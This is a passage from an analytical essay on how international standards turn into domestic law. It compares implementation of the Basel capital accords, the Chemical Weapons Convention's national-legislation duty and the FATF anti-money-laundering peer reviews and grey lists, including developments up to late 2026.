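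Congress held hearings in 2005 and 2006. Most congressional districts contain small or medium-sized banks, while the largest banks are concentrated in a few states, so members of both parties were sympathetic to the community banks. Some of them proposed a bill that would have made the agencies agree on a single American position before negotiating in Basel. It did not pass, but the regulators understood that Congress was concerned about the community banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures deposits and deals with failed banks, separately worried that large banks would end up with too little capital.

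The agencies postponed their formal proposal to September 2006 and added safeguards against a steep fall in capital. They then proposed a lighter revision of Basel I for small banks. Citigroup, JPMorgan and two other large banks complained that the new draft was inconsistent with the accord's aims and would favour foreign competitors. The final rule appeared in December 2007, after the accord's deadline. It included a temporary floor under capital requirements and kept the leverage ratio, an older American requirement that compares capital with total assets without weighting them by risk. In practice the United States had not implemented Basel II when the financial crisis broke out in 2008.

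That counts as a failure of compliance, but probably a fortunate one, because the accord would have let the largest American banks enter the crisis with less capital. Domestic resistance to an international standard can make the resulting rule stricter as well as weaker.

The EU adopted its Basel II legislation in June 2006 with little opposition. It applied the rules to every bank, and many smaller banks could use a simple version of the internal models. In a study for the Commission, the estimated effect on European banks' capital ranged from a 3 per cent cut to a 2 per cent increase, so few banks had a reason to oppose the legislation.

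### Basel III in the United States and Europe

American regulators proposed rules to implement Basel III in June 2012 and received more than 2,000 comments. Community bankers sent a petition with over 14,000 signatures, and more than fifty senators wrote to warn of unintended consequences for small banks. The final rule of 2013 gave small banks some relief, including on mortgages, and imposed an additional leverage requirement on eight of the largest American banks. The Basel Committee judged the United States "largely compliant" with Basel III.

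In Europe, the smaller and more traditional banks now stood to lose. Many of them relied on hybrids, instruments that mix features of debt and equity, which Basel III no longer accepted as capital. French groups that combined a bank with an insurer wanted to keep counting the same capital twice, once for each business. These banks failed to persuade the Committee, so they turned to the European Parliament and their own governments, with support from business associations that feared a shortage of credit. The EU's 2013 legislation allowed some hybrids and the double counting, and lowered the risk weight on loans to small and medium-sized companies. A British Treasury minister said of the draft, "We are not implementing the Basel agreement." The Committee found the EU "materially non-compliant".

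The United States and the EU each complied with one accord but not the other, so no permanent feature of either system can explain the pattern alone. Quaglia's explanation, that compliance depends on who loses at home, fits all four outcomes. But four cases are few, and Dodd-Frank could also explain American compliance with Basel III. Congress had already ordered higher capital requirements, so regulators would have had to raise them even without an accord. By the test that Downs and colleagues proposed, Basel III was therefore a shallower commitment for the United States than it looks.

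*The Power of Delay* (2021) extends the comparison to all the Committee's members, using a new dataset of when each one implemented the separate components of Basel III between 2011 and 2019. Countries where companies get most of their finance from banks, rather than by selling shares and bonds, were quicker to implement the components that suited their banks and slower to implement those that did not.

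The article attributes this to structural power, meaning that a government whose economy runs on bank loans has to look after its banks even if they never lobby. Quaglia's account instead attributes it to petitions and alliances. The two explanations are hard to separate in practice, since a bank the economy depends on can also easily get a meeting with a minister. Both imply that national politics continues to determine what an international standard amounts to after it has been agreed.

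### Basel III in late 2026

Nine years after the Committee finished the last part of Basel III, the United States still has no final rule to implement it. The banking agencies first tried in July 2023, and Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes the March 2026 package as a second full attempt. The 2023 plan would have raised large banks' capital requirements by about 20 per cent. According to Asharq Al-Awsat, banks campaigned against it and got Republicans and dozens of Democrats in Congress to press the Federal Reserve to reconsider, and this prolonged the work until the Trump administration took over. The new plan would lower the same requirements by 4.8 per cent.

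Regulators presented both plans as implementations of the 2017 standards, although the first raised capital requirements by a fifth and the second reduced them. Both changes are measured against existing American requirements, some of which have nothing to do with Basel, so the reduction does not prove that the second plan falls short of the international minimum. But the two plans do show that the existence of an accord is a poor guide to whether a leading state will raise or lower its requirements.

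On 1 December 2026, Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress that she expected the central bank to vote on the final rule by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, 2026). Banks were still asking for adjustments, though bankers no longer expected large changes. One request concerns credit lines that a bank can cancel at any time, such as the unused part of a credit card limit. These currently need no capital, but the proposal would require capital against 10 per cent of the unused amount, according to Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026).

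Some executives are more concerned about how long the rule will last. They told reporters they hoped Bowman would win over Democratic appointees on the Federal Reserve's board, because a later administration would find a bipartisan rule harder to reverse. Regulators with delegated authority can adopt an international standard without a vote in Congress, but their successors can also abandon it without one. Senator Markey had a similar worry about promises between presidents.

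The EU is further along and has applied most of the Basel III reforms since 1 January 2025. But it has repeatedly deferred the rules on market risk, which cover losses on the securities that banks trade, most recently to 1 January 2027, according to A&O Shearman's *EC adopts Delegated Regulation on market risk prudential requirements for EU banks* (2026). In June 2026 the Commission also adopted temporary measures to soften those rules, because it expected other major jurisdictions to apply them even later and wanted to protect European banks from a disadvantage, as Regulation Tomorrow's *Commission adopts Delegated Regulation amending market risk requirements* (2026) explains. The European Commission (2026) said the measures would give it time to watch those jurisdictions before settling on a long-term approach.

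Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority published its final Basel 3.1 rules in January 2026. They start on 1 January 2027, a year later than it once planned, but banks that use internal models for market risk have until 1 January 2028, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA final policy on implementation of Basel 3.1 standards* (2026).

In the 1980s the United States wanted a common standard because it did not want to regulate alone, and it used access to its market to press other countries to adopt one. Now the United States is holding back, and the same fear of regulating alone gives the EU a reason to wait. Competitive pressure helped to create Basel I, but it favours a common standard only while a major financial centre is pushing for one.

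### Rules written for other countries' banks

Low-income and lower-middle-income countries had almost no say in the accords, but many are adopting them anyway. *Basel Standards and Developing Countries* (Beck, Dafe and colleagues, 2018) argues that Basel II and III poorly suit these countries' financial systems and the risks their banks face. The Committee's members, which are the major advanced and emerging economies, design the standards for themselves. A regulator with few staff may then assign them to check elaborate risk models when ordinary bad loans are the greater danger.

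These countries may adopt much less of the Basel standards than the headline numbers suggest. Jones and Zeitz found that most countries outside the Committee have implemented Basel II and III in a shallow and highly selective way. They attribute this to the complexity of the standards, which developing countries can't fully use without substantial modification, and to missing institutions such as credit rating agencies. For example, a rule that bases the risk weight of a company loan on the company's credit rating is of little use in a country where few companies are rated.

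How reassuring this is depends on what the regulators leave out. If they adopt the simple parts and skip the ones their banks do not need, they are adapting the standard sensibly, and the criticism is much weaker. If they adopt complicated rules but do not apply them, they bear some of the cost and gain little safety. Either way, the number of countries that have adopted a Basel accord is a poor measure of how much it has changed what banks do.

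## The Chemical Weapons Convention: a treaty that obliges its members to legislate

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they own. It opened for signature in January 1993, entered into force on 29 April 1997, and now has 193 member states. Unlike the Basel accords, the Convention is legally binding. It also requires each member to pass national laws that stop people and companies from making or using chemical weapons.

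The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, oversees the treaty. Its members meet at a yearly conference, 41 of them serve in rotation on an Executive Council, and a permanent staff, the Technical Secretariat, runs the inspections.

### What the Convention bans

Members may not develop, produce, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. Any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) counts as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. A few litres of hydrogen cyanide are therefore a chemical weapon if a cult keeps them to kill people, even though a factory may keep tonnes of it for industrial use.

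A definition this broad covers poisons that nobody has invented yet, but inspectors can't use it to decide which factories to visit. The Convention therefore also sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules, by their importance for making weapons and how many peaceful uses they have. Schedule 1 chemicals have few peaceful uses and include mustard gas, ricin and the nerve agents sarin and VX. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, which armies have used as weapons but industry also uses in large quantities.

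Each member must report every year how much of these chemicals its companies make, use or trade, if the amounts exceed certain thresholds. It must also register plants that make more than 30 tonnes of an unlisted chemical containing phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine. *Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bowman, 2002), a briefing for the US Congress, calls this the most intrusive checking system of any arms control treaty because it extends to civilian plants.

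OPCW inspectors visit weapons depots and destruction plants systematically and leave instruments there to monitor them continuously. They make routine or random visits to declared civilian plants, depending on the types and amounts of chemicals handled there. At any other site, a member that suspects another of cheating can request a "challenge inspection".

Suppose a company makes 50 tonnes of an unlisted pesticide ingredient that contains phosphorus. The treaty binds the company's government, which must register the plant. If the company withholds its figures or refuses to admit inspectors, the government will break the treaty unless it has a law that compels the company to cooperate. An arms control treaty that covered only armies would need much less domestic law, because a government can order its own soldiers to comply.

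### What Article VII requires

Article VII of the Convention requires each member to forbid people and companies to do what the treaty forbids states to do, and to back the ban with criminal penalties. Those penalties must also apply to the member's citizens abroad. Each member must set up or designate a national authority to deal with the OPCW and other members, and must tell the OPCW which laws and administrative measures it has adopted.

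Members legislate through their own constitutional processes, so they can choose the legal form. Some pass a separate statute, while others add the offences to a general penal code.

Since 2013, the OPCW has compared each member's law with a list of seven "initial measures". The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) describes them as the minimum for a country that has neither chemical weapons nor a chemical industry it must declare. They are:

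1. definitions that match the Convention's
2. controls on toxic chemicals, including reports on imports and exports
3. the prohibitions themselves
4. penalties
5. application of the criminal law to citizens abroad
6. a legal basis for issuing regulations
7. a national authority

A country with a declarable chemical industry also needs legislation that makes companies supply information for declarations, licenses any plant that makes Schedule 1 chemicals, gives inspectors access, and protects the trade secrets they see.

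One premise of the domestic-first argument is that a state cannot promise what it has no regulator to deliver. The Convention let states join without a regulator and required them to create one. Every member except Somalia, 192 of 193, has now designated a national authority. This is evidence against the premise, but it is weaker than it first appears, because a government can designate an office in an existing ministry without giving it staff or powers.

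### The United States from signature to enforcement

The United States signed the Convention on 13 January 1993, in the last days of George H. W. Bush's presidency. President Clinton sent it to the Senate that November. Over the next three Congresses, four committees held thirteen hearings on it. The Senate planned to vote in September 1996, but the treaty's supporters postponed the vote because they were not sure of winning. On 24 April 1997, five days before the Convention entered into force, the Senate approved it by 74 votes to 26, seven more than the two-thirds it needed.

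The Senate approved the treaty with 28 conditions that senators had negotiated with the White House. Many protected the Senate's own powers or required reports from the president. One capped the American contribution to the OPCW at $25 million, with some exceptions, and several restricted inspections. The draft resolution contained five other conditions that the two sides had not agreed on, and the Senate voted them all down.

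The treaty still needed an implementing law. A week before the vote, Senators Richard Lugar and Joe Biden had introduced the administration's draft, the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1997*. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced the whole text with its own, and the Senate passed the new version unanimously on 23 May 1997.

A dispute over Iran then delayed the bill. In November 1997 the House added the Senate's text to a bill that imposed sanctions over Iran's missile programme. Both chambers passed the combined bill, but Clinton vetoed it on 23 June 1998. Bowman explains that Clinton objected to the sanctions, not the chemical weapons provisions. In October 1998 Congress put the same provisions into a large spending act, which Clinton signed, and they became the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998*.

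The Act required the president to designate the State Department as the national authority and to choose which agencies would write the regulations. Clinton made the designation on 25 June 1999, almost 26 months after the Convention entered into force. The detailed rules for companies came after that.

The United States was a member of the Convention for nearly eighteen months before it had a statute to implement the treaty, and for longer before it had a national authority. Judged by when states settled the text, it is international-first, like Britain and Japan, but unlike them it accepted the treaty's obligations before it had the means to fulfil them.

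The US Senate approved the treaty before Congress had passed the implementing law. This counts somewhat against the premise that a legislature that will not pass a law will not approve a treaty requiring one, though nothing suggests that Congress was unwilling to pass the law. Twenty-six senators opposed the treaty, but none opposed the implementing bill a month later. Some of the 26 may have accepted the bill because the country was by then committed, or because the committee had added protections they wanted. Either way, the treaty was harder to pass than the bill, as the Senate's higher threshold for treaties would suggest.

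### The limits Congress put on inspections

The 1998 Act let the government inspect private plants alongside the OPCW, but it also restricted what the inspectors could do. Most seriously, it allows the president to refuse an inspection that "may cause a threat to U.S. national security interests". Bowman notes that the Convention has no provision for refusing an inspection. Critics said using this power could put the United States in breach of the treaty. They also feared that other governments would copy the clause even if no president ever used it.

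Another restriction bars the OPCW from sending samples collected in the United States to laboratories abroad. It was meant to protect commercial and military secrets. But if every country did the same, inspectors who suspected a government of cheating would have to test the evidence on that government's territory.

If a company does not consent to an inspection, the Senate's conditions for approving the treaty require the government to get an administrative search warrant for a routine inspection or a criminal search warrant for a challenge inspection. Congress also exempted some unlisted organic chemicals and by-products in waste from reporting and inspection, partly to spare paper manufacturers. Critics thought the exemption was worded too broadly and would rule out a useful way to take samples with little intrusion on a plant.

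The Act also deals at length with trade secrets. A company that believes an inspector has leaked its secrets can sue the US government. Once the company has made an initial case, the government has to disprove it. If the government loses, it must impose sanctions on the inspector for at least ten years, including blocking the inspector's assets. A foreign government that knowingly helped to leak the information faces sanctions for at least five years.

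Supporters of the Convention had hoped to soften these provisions when the House and Senate met to reconcile their versions of the bill. They had no chance to do so, because the House copied the Senate's text unchanged into the Iran bill and then into the spending act.

This resembles the second stage in Quaglia's account of the Basel accords, when countries put the agreed text into domestic law. When a treaty requires a law, the legislature can take back part of what the negotiators conceded. The American limits made the Convention less demanding for the United States than its text suggests, but they did not stop it from working.

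### Which duties were new in American law

The United States had already made some of the Convention's promises. In September 1989 it agreed with the Soviet Union to exchange data on their chemical weapons stockpiles and to hold trial inspections. In June 1990 the two governments signed an agreement on ending production of chemical weapons and destroying existing stocks. They had still not carried it out by 2002, but it is good evidence that, before states had settled the Convention, the US government already meant to give up most of its weapons.

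The United States also already coordinated its export controls through the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that control exports that could help someone make chemical weapons. One of the Senate's conditions required the president to get assurances from the other members that the Convention was consistent with keeping those controls.

The duties on private companies were a much bigger change. The administration's bill proposed a new chapter of the federal criminal code, with sentences of up to life in prison for anyone who made, owned, transferred or used a chemical weapon. It would have applied to anyone in the United States and to Americans abroad. Companies would have had to keep records of the chemicals the treaty covers, report on them to the Department of Commerce, and admit inspectors. Killing someone with poison was already a crime, but no country could have had a law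 admitting OPCW inspectors to its chemical plants before states agreed to create the OPCW.

For that duty, the Convention therefore came before domestic regulation even on the strictest reading, which Basel I does not meet. The United States was also a leading state in the chemical weapons negotiations, so it was not merely adopting a rule made by others.

A defender of the domestic-first argument can reasonably reply that the Convention's central promise, to give up the weapons, followed a decision Washington had already made. In Downs and colleagues' terms, the Convention was fairly shallow for the United States on stockpiles, because the country was planning to destroy much of its own anyway. It was deeper on industrial inspections, which the country would hardly have invited otherwise, and Congress chose to restrict those inspections.

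### How many members have passed the laws

Most members took a long time to legislate. In October 2003, more than six years after the Convention entered into force, the members adopted an action plan to speed this up. By then, about 60 per cent had told the OPCW what measures they had taken, and only about a third reported legislation in all the key areas, according to *Capacity Building to Prevent and Respond to Chemical Terrorism* (2025).

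The OPCW's later counts use the seven initial measures, so they are only loosely comparable with the 2003 figure. The table draws on the 2021 and 2024 editions of the OPCW's *Overview of the Status of the Implementation of Article VII* and on the 2025 overview, which also gives figures for 2013. Figures from 2021 onwards are for 31 July of each year.

| Year | Members with at least some of the legislation | Members with all initial measures | Members with no legislation reported |
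|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 142 | 107 | 47 |
| 2021 | 158 | 118 | 35 |
| 2024 | 164 | 128 | 29 |
| 2025 | 166 | 130 | 27 |

After 28 years, about two-thirds of the members had the minimum set of laws. From 2021 to 2025, an average of three members a year completed it. At that pace, the remaining 63 would need another 21 years.

Members supply these figures themselves through a yearly OPCW questionnaire, and if a government does not answer, its earlier status generally stands. In 2025 the OPCW received 136 replies, but only nine came from the 27 countries with no reported law. Some governments reported less complete laws than they had the year before, which the OPCW attributes partly to poor record-keeping. The OPCW checks some of the claims, and in 2021, for example, it corrected one country's status after reviewing the law. It also has copies of at least some of the legislation from 159 members,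 though it cannot tell from these whether the laws are enforced.

The gaps vary widely by region. All 23 members in Eastern Europe report the full set, as do 26 of the 29 in the group that covers Western Europe and countries such as the United States and Australia. In Africa, 25 of 52 do. The 2021 overview found small island states especially slow to respond because they have few officials. But these states also have no large chemical industries, so a missing law in Tuvalu probably matters much less than one in a country with many chemical plants.

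Few of these governments openly object to legislating. Of the 27 without a reported law, 25 have told the OPCW that they have a draft, though some drafts have been stalled for years. The Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned theirs and plan to start again. The OPCW mentions competing priorities, changes of government, staff turnover and a lack of people who know how to write such a law as obstacles. In 2025 the Philippines, another latecomer, joined the list of countries with all the initial measures.

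Updating the laws has been slow as well. In November 2019 the members agreed to change Schedule 1, effective for all of them on 7 June 2020. Five years later, only 82 members had applied the change domestically or had laws that adjusted automatically. Another 12 were working on it, and the remaining 99 had not adopted it or had not told the OPCW. A country that copied the Convention's list into a statute may have to amend the statute each time the list changes. Countries can avoid this if their laws refer directly to the Convention's list.

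### The pressure to join and the pressure to legislate

Members must restrict their trade with countries outside the Convention. They may not export Schedule 1 chemicals to non-members. A ban on trading Schedule 2 chemicals with non-members, with some exceptions, took effect in 2000, three years after the treaty entered into force. Members may sell Schedule 3 chemicals to a non-member only with an assurance that the buyer will use them for permitted purposes.

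A chemical company in a non-member country therefore loses both suppliers and customers, so it has a reason to want its government to join. It loses more of them as more countries join. When the United States became the 75th country to ratify, such a company could still trade with more than a hundred other countries. By April 2002 the treaty had 145 members, and with 193 the company has almost no countries left to trade with.

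The growth in membership fits this explanation but does not prove it. Most countries had no chemical weapons to give up, so joining required little of them. They also gained a right to ask for inspections of their neighbours.

The trade limits explain much less about why countries legislate, because they depend only on membership. A state escapes them by joining, even if it never passes the laws that Article VII requires. This probably explains a good part of the gap between the 193 members and the 130 that have a full set of initial measures. A trade penalty for members without adequate laws would have given them a stronger reason to legislate, but it would have fallen mainly on small and poor countries.

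The OPCW relies on help and reminders instead. It reviews draft laws, pairs experienced national authorities with newer ones, and runs workshops for officials. In the year to July 2025 it also ran a programme for four senior decision makers from a single country, to persuade them that the legislation was important.

It is hard to tell how much the action plan has achieved. About a third of the 150 or so members had comprehensive laws in 2003, which is roughly 50 countries, and the number had risen to 107 by 2013. It grew by five or six a year in that decade, compared with about two a year over the following twelve years. The action plan may have caused the faster growth. But the countries that found legislating easiest would probably have acted in the first decade anyway, and the change in the OPCW's criteria makes the comparison less reliable.

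The OPCW may soon have less help to offer. In November 2026 its director-general, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that about a quarter of the year's budget, some 20 million euros, remained unpaid. She said she had asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December (TASS, *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1*, 2026).

### Governments that break the ban

One objection to counting laws is that a government can have complete legislation and still use chemical weapons. Russia is the clearest example, if the accusations against it are true. The OPCW lists it among the countries whose legislation covers all the initial measures. In November 2026, Britain told the other members that Russia was the gravest threat to the Convention. The Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* accuses Russian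 operatives of using a Novichok nerve agent in England in 2018, in an attack that led to the death of Dawn Sturgess. It also blames Russia for poisoning the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related agent in 2020, and says Russian forces are using riot control agents on the battlefield in Ukraine.

These are one member's accusations. Ukraine published its own investigation that month, and Britain says OPCW staff confirmed that the investigation's methods met their standards. But Britain was still asking for an independent OPCW investigation to identify those responsible. US intelligence officials already believed by 2002 that Russia's declarations under the 1989 agreement were incomplete, particularly on new types of chemical weapon.

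Syria illustrates a different problem from Russia. It joined the Convention in 2013 and had still not reported an implementing law by July 2025, so it never had a good law on paper that the government could ignore. A 2026 OPCW report cites a July 2020 decision by the organisation's Executive Council on Syria's "possession and use" of chemical weapons. Syria's new government, which took power after the fall of Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, says that Assad's forces used such weapons widely against civilians.

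Assad's government had also hidden part of its programme. It declared 26 sites, but more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons* (2026). In May 2026, inspectors working with the new government found a large undeclared stock of weapons, as Asharq Al-Awsat reported.

The main purpose of implementing laws is to control private people and companies, so neither case shows that they are useless. A law like Japan's gives the police grounds to arrest members of a cult before they release any sarin, but it is much less likely to stop a president who controls the police and the prosecutors. The Convention tries to restrain governments through inspections and pressure from other members, but these did not prevent the use of chemical weapons in Syria.

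The two cases limit what the adoption figures can prove. The figures are evidence that a treaty can lead countries to write laws, including some that had none before, but not that those countries obey the treaty. Syria's recent progress, for example, owes more to a change of government than to legislation. The new authorities opened weapons sites to inspectors, and in July 2026 the OPCW restored Syria's voting rights (AP, 2026). The following month, OPCW inspectors verified the destruction of 42 munitions, which Britain welcomed in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*.

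## The FATF recommendations: peer review and public lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention restricts trade with countries that have not joined, but members that fail to pass the laws it requires face no such restriction. The Financial Action Task Force's recommendations are not legally binding, but the organization publicly names countries whose laws or enforcement fall short, whether or not they are members. Banks elsewhere then become warier of dealing with those countries.

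The G7 created FATF in 1989 to combat money laundering. FATF took on terrorist financing in 2001 and the financing of weapons of mass destruction in 2012, according to *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. By 2021 it had 37 member jurisdictions and two member organisations, but *Economic Consequences of FATF Greylisting* (Morris, Howell and de Koker, 2021) reports that more than 200 jurisdictions had made a political commitment to its standards. Most of these jurisdictions belong to one of nine regional bodies that FATF accredits.

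### What the recommendations ask a country to enact

According to Fracassi, Lee and Roukny's *No Country for Dirty Money?*, the forty recommendations cover checks on customers, reports of suspicious transactions, cooperation with other countries, and the transparency of beneficial ownership. A company's beneficial owners are the people who really own or control it, whatever names appear on its papers.

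Suppose an official takes a bribe of $1 million and wants to buy a flat abroad. If he pays from his own account, his bank may ask where the money came from. So he has a lawyer set up a company, moves the money into the company's account and buys the flat in the company's name. In a country that follows the recommendations, the bank has to find out who really owns the company. The lawyer and the estate agent have similar duties, and the police can quickly find this out too.

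Each of these steps needs domestic law, because banks and lawyers have good reasons not to hand over a client's secrets unless the law compels them. Banks and lawyers also need an agency to send their reports to. The legal scholar Malala (2026) explains in *Nigeria and Kenya Have a Money Laundering Problem* that every country now has one, usually called a financial intelligence unit, which analyses the reports and passes them to the police, prosecutors or tax authorities.

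### Where the recommendations came first

The FATF recommendations were not international-first under the strictest definition, because the United States already had money-laundering laws when the G7 created FATF. They don't meet the looser definition either, at least for money laundering in general, because the United States was one of the leading states.

For follower states, whether the international rule came before domestic law depends on the subject. FATF's members set the standards, and most of the 200 or so jurisdictions that have committed to them are not members. Some of these may already have had laws against money laundering, but FATF keeps adding subjects that few countries can have legislated on. In June 2026, for example, Iraq agreed to create a legal framework for companies that deal in virtual assets such as cryptocurrency, according to Shafaq News' *Global financial watchdog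 returns Iraq to financial crime list*. FATF already had a standard for such companies, so for Iraq the international rule came first.

In 2016 FATF gave the United States its lowest rating for the transparency of company ownership. The Corporate Transparency Act, which required companies to report their owners to the federal government, became law on 1 January 2021. A leading state therefore accepted an international standard years before it had a matching law, which counts against the premise that a state needs a domestic rule before it can agree to an international one. But the standard was easy to accept because it had no legal force, and the United States has since exempted its own companies from the law.

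### From evaluation to listing

FATF and the regional bodies review each country about once every ten years, in a process called mutual evaluation. Experts from other countries read its laws and visit to interview officials and private firms. FATF's plenary, the regular meeting of its members, then discusses and adopts the experts' report.

The assessors give two sets of ratings. The first is for technical compliance, which means having the laws, institutions and powers that the recommendations call for. The assessors rate the country as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant on each of the forty recommendations.

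The second is for effectiveness, which FATF has rated since 2013. The assessors judge how far the country achieves eleven practical goals, called immediate outcomes, and rate each as high, substantial, moderate or low. A substantial rating means the country largely achieves the goal and needs only moderate improvements, according to Legal 500's *A Passing Grade With Homework* (2026). A country with excellent laws that its prosecutors rarely enforce should do well on technical compliance but badly on effectiveness.

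Most countries then go into regular follow-up and report back after three years. Those with worse ratings go into enhanced follow-up, which involves more frequent reporting. The worst performers face a review that can end in a public listing. Morris and colleagues give the thresholds for the round of evaluations that ended in 2024, and a country had to meet only one of those in a column:

| Type of rating | Enhanced follow-up | Review that can lead to listing |
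|---|---|---|
| Recommendations rated partially compliant or non-compliant | 8 or more | 20 or more |
| The same poor ratings on recommendations FATF treats as most important | 1 or more of 5 | 3 or more of 6 |
| Outcomes rated moderate or low | 7 or more | 9 or more, including at least 2 low |
| Outcomes rated low | 4 or more | 6 or more |

FATF can also review a country that stays out of the regional bodies or won't let them publish its evaluation results on time, and members can nominate a country for review if they consider it risky.

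A country that enters the review because of its ratings has a year to improve before FATF considers naming it. FATF gives priority to countries with larger financial sectors, such as those with at least $5 billion in assets. If the country has made too little progress after that year, FATF draws up an action plan with it and asks for a high-level political commitment to carry it out. FATF may then put the country on its list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", known as the grey list.

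The black list is for countries with more serious failings. FATF asks governments to make their banks examine business with these countries more closely and, in the worst cases, to take countermeasures against them.

To leave the grey list, a country must carry out all or nearly all of its plan. Assessors then visit to check that the reforms are under way and that the government can sustain them. If they are satisfied, the plenary can remove the country at its next meeting.

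Under this procedure, FATF accepts promises from governments that have yet to pass or enforce the necessary laws, but it keeps the country's name on a public list until assessors have seen results. This qualifies the premise that other states will not believe a promise without a domestic law behind it. A commitment can be credible before the law is in place if outsiders can check progress and the country faces some penalty in the meantime.

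### The lists in late 2026

In February 2026 the grey list had 22 countries, all named in Business Standard's *FATF adds Kuwait, Papua New Guinea to increased monitoring list* (2026). In June FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq, and removed Namibia and Algeria, according to a US Treasury summary in EIN Presswire's *Financial Action Task Force’s June 2026 Working Group and Plenary* (2026).

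On 30 October FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of Congo and Monaco from its grey list and added no countries, which leaves 18 on the list. The black list is still Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, as National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026) reports. FATF calls for countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, but only for closer checks on business with Myanmar. It has told Myanmar and Vietnam, which is on the grey list, that it expects progress by February 2027.

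### How Côte d'Ivoire left the grey list

FATF put Côte d'Ivoire on the grey list on 25 October 2024 because of weaknesses in how the country detected and prevented illicit transactions. The government agreed to an action plan on supervision, investigations, information sharing and enforcement. On 19 June 2026 FATF decided that Côte d'Ivoire had substantially completed the plan, which allowed assessors to visit, and the plenary removed the country from the list on 30 October. The process took two years, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026).

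The country tightened its supervision of banks, made ownership information easier to get, cooperated more with foreign investigators, and investigated and prosecuted more cases. Officials do much of this work, and a government can do some of it without passing a new law. The grey list is therefore partly a way of getting countries to use the powers they already have.

The dates of Côte d'Ivoire's reforms and their match with the plan are consistent with the listing having caused them, but don't show how much the country would have done anyway. One of Nigeria's reforms can be tied to the list more closely. FATF listed Nigeria in 2023 and has since removed it. Nigeria's customs service had the legal power to enforce currency declarations at airports, but the airports authority controlled some of the equipment for finding hidden cash. According to Malala, the two agencies set up special declaration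 rooms at major airports as part of the effort to get off the list.

A country removed from the grey list can return to it, as Iraq did eight years after FATF stopped monitoring it in 2018. Iraq's latest evaluation dates from November 2024, so it had about a year and a half to improve before the listing. It had made some progress, including on controls over who may enter the financial market, but FATF wanted more investigations and better use of financial information. A country may also return to the list because FATF's test has become harder. When Iraq left monitoring, either FATF had not yet made several of the demands in Iraq's current plan, or Iraq had satisfied FATF without meeting them.

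### Whether listing changes laws

FATF began naming countries in June 2000. Its first list had 15 names, by Morris and colleagues' count, including the Bahamas, the Cayman Islands, Israel, Liechtenstein, Panama, the Philippines and Russia. It had named 23 by 2006. FATF used 25 criteria to find countries with "serious systemic problems", but it did not first fully evaluate each country or consider whether a small administration could meet its demands. Morris and colleagues describe the rhetoric of those years as uncompromising, with thinly veiled hints of economic isolation.

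By October 2006 FATF had removed every country from this first list. It called the process highly successful, because all the jurisdictions it named in 2000 and 2001 had made significant progress. That is some evidence that naming countries works, but FATF was judging its own programme. It chose whom to list, decided what counted as progress and had an interest in announcing a success. Its later record also depends on its own judgement of progress. White & Case reported in 2023 that FATF had removed 76 of the 98 countries it had publicly listed.

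The Philippines faced both FATF and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows a rough comparison. It was on FATF's list in 2000 and had satisfied FATF by 2006 at the latest. Its Senate passed a chemical weapons bill only 31 years after the country signed the Convention. The obvious difference is that foreign banks took notice of the FATF list, while nobody penalised the Philippines for its missing chemical weapons law. Money laundering may also have mattered more to Filipino politicians for other reasons, so the contrast is only suggestive. By October 2023 the Philippines was back on FATF's list, though it has since left.

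A listing can help a government that already wants a new law. Morris and colleagues note that governments have cited the possible economic damage to weaken domestic opposition to stricter rules, while businesses and civil society groups have cited it to press governments to comply. Of the four routes by which rules spread, this looks most like coercion, although some of the pressure comes from the country's own citizens. Fear of a listing can therefore change laws even if the actual damage would be small.

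FATF's fixed schedule of country reviews provides better evidence of causation. Fracassi and colleagues use the ratings from the rounds of 2004–2014 and 2014–2024, which covered 187 and 194 jurisdictions. FATF sets the order of evaluations at the start of each round, mainly according to when it last reviewed each country. The timing of a country's review is therefore unlikely to depend on whether its government has just become keener on fighting crime. This is fairly close to the coin toss in the imaginary comparison of two countries, except that chance decides when a country is reviewed rather than whether it is a member.

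They found that more than 85 per cent of the improvement in countries' ratings came in the three years between an evaluation and its follow-up report, and less than 15 per cent came in the roughly seven years between reviews. Countries therefore improved at least thirteen times as fast while under review. This is good evidence that peer review prompts change, including in the many countries that FATF never lists.

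The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. FATF revises its standards and methods at the start of each round, so a country that improved between reviews might appear to have stood still because the new test was harder. During follow-up, by contrast, countries can ask FATF to raise particular ratings, and they have an incentive to pick those that are likely to go up. These effects may explain part of the difference, but they are unlikely to explain a thirteenfold one.

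Fracassi and colleagues also found that a country's wealth and size explained most of the variation in compliance. They think this is because the system has large fixed costs. A small country needs a financial intelligence unit and trained supervisors much as a large one does, but has fewer taxpayers to fund them. Even if pressure persuades its government to comply, the country may still lack the officials to do so.

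### How much a listing costs

FATF cannot fine anyone. A listing harms a country largely through banks, which have to consider the country's status when they assess risk. Extra checks on a customer take staff time and sometimes an outside investigator's report, so a bank may decide the customer is no longer worth keeping, which White & Case calls "de-risking".

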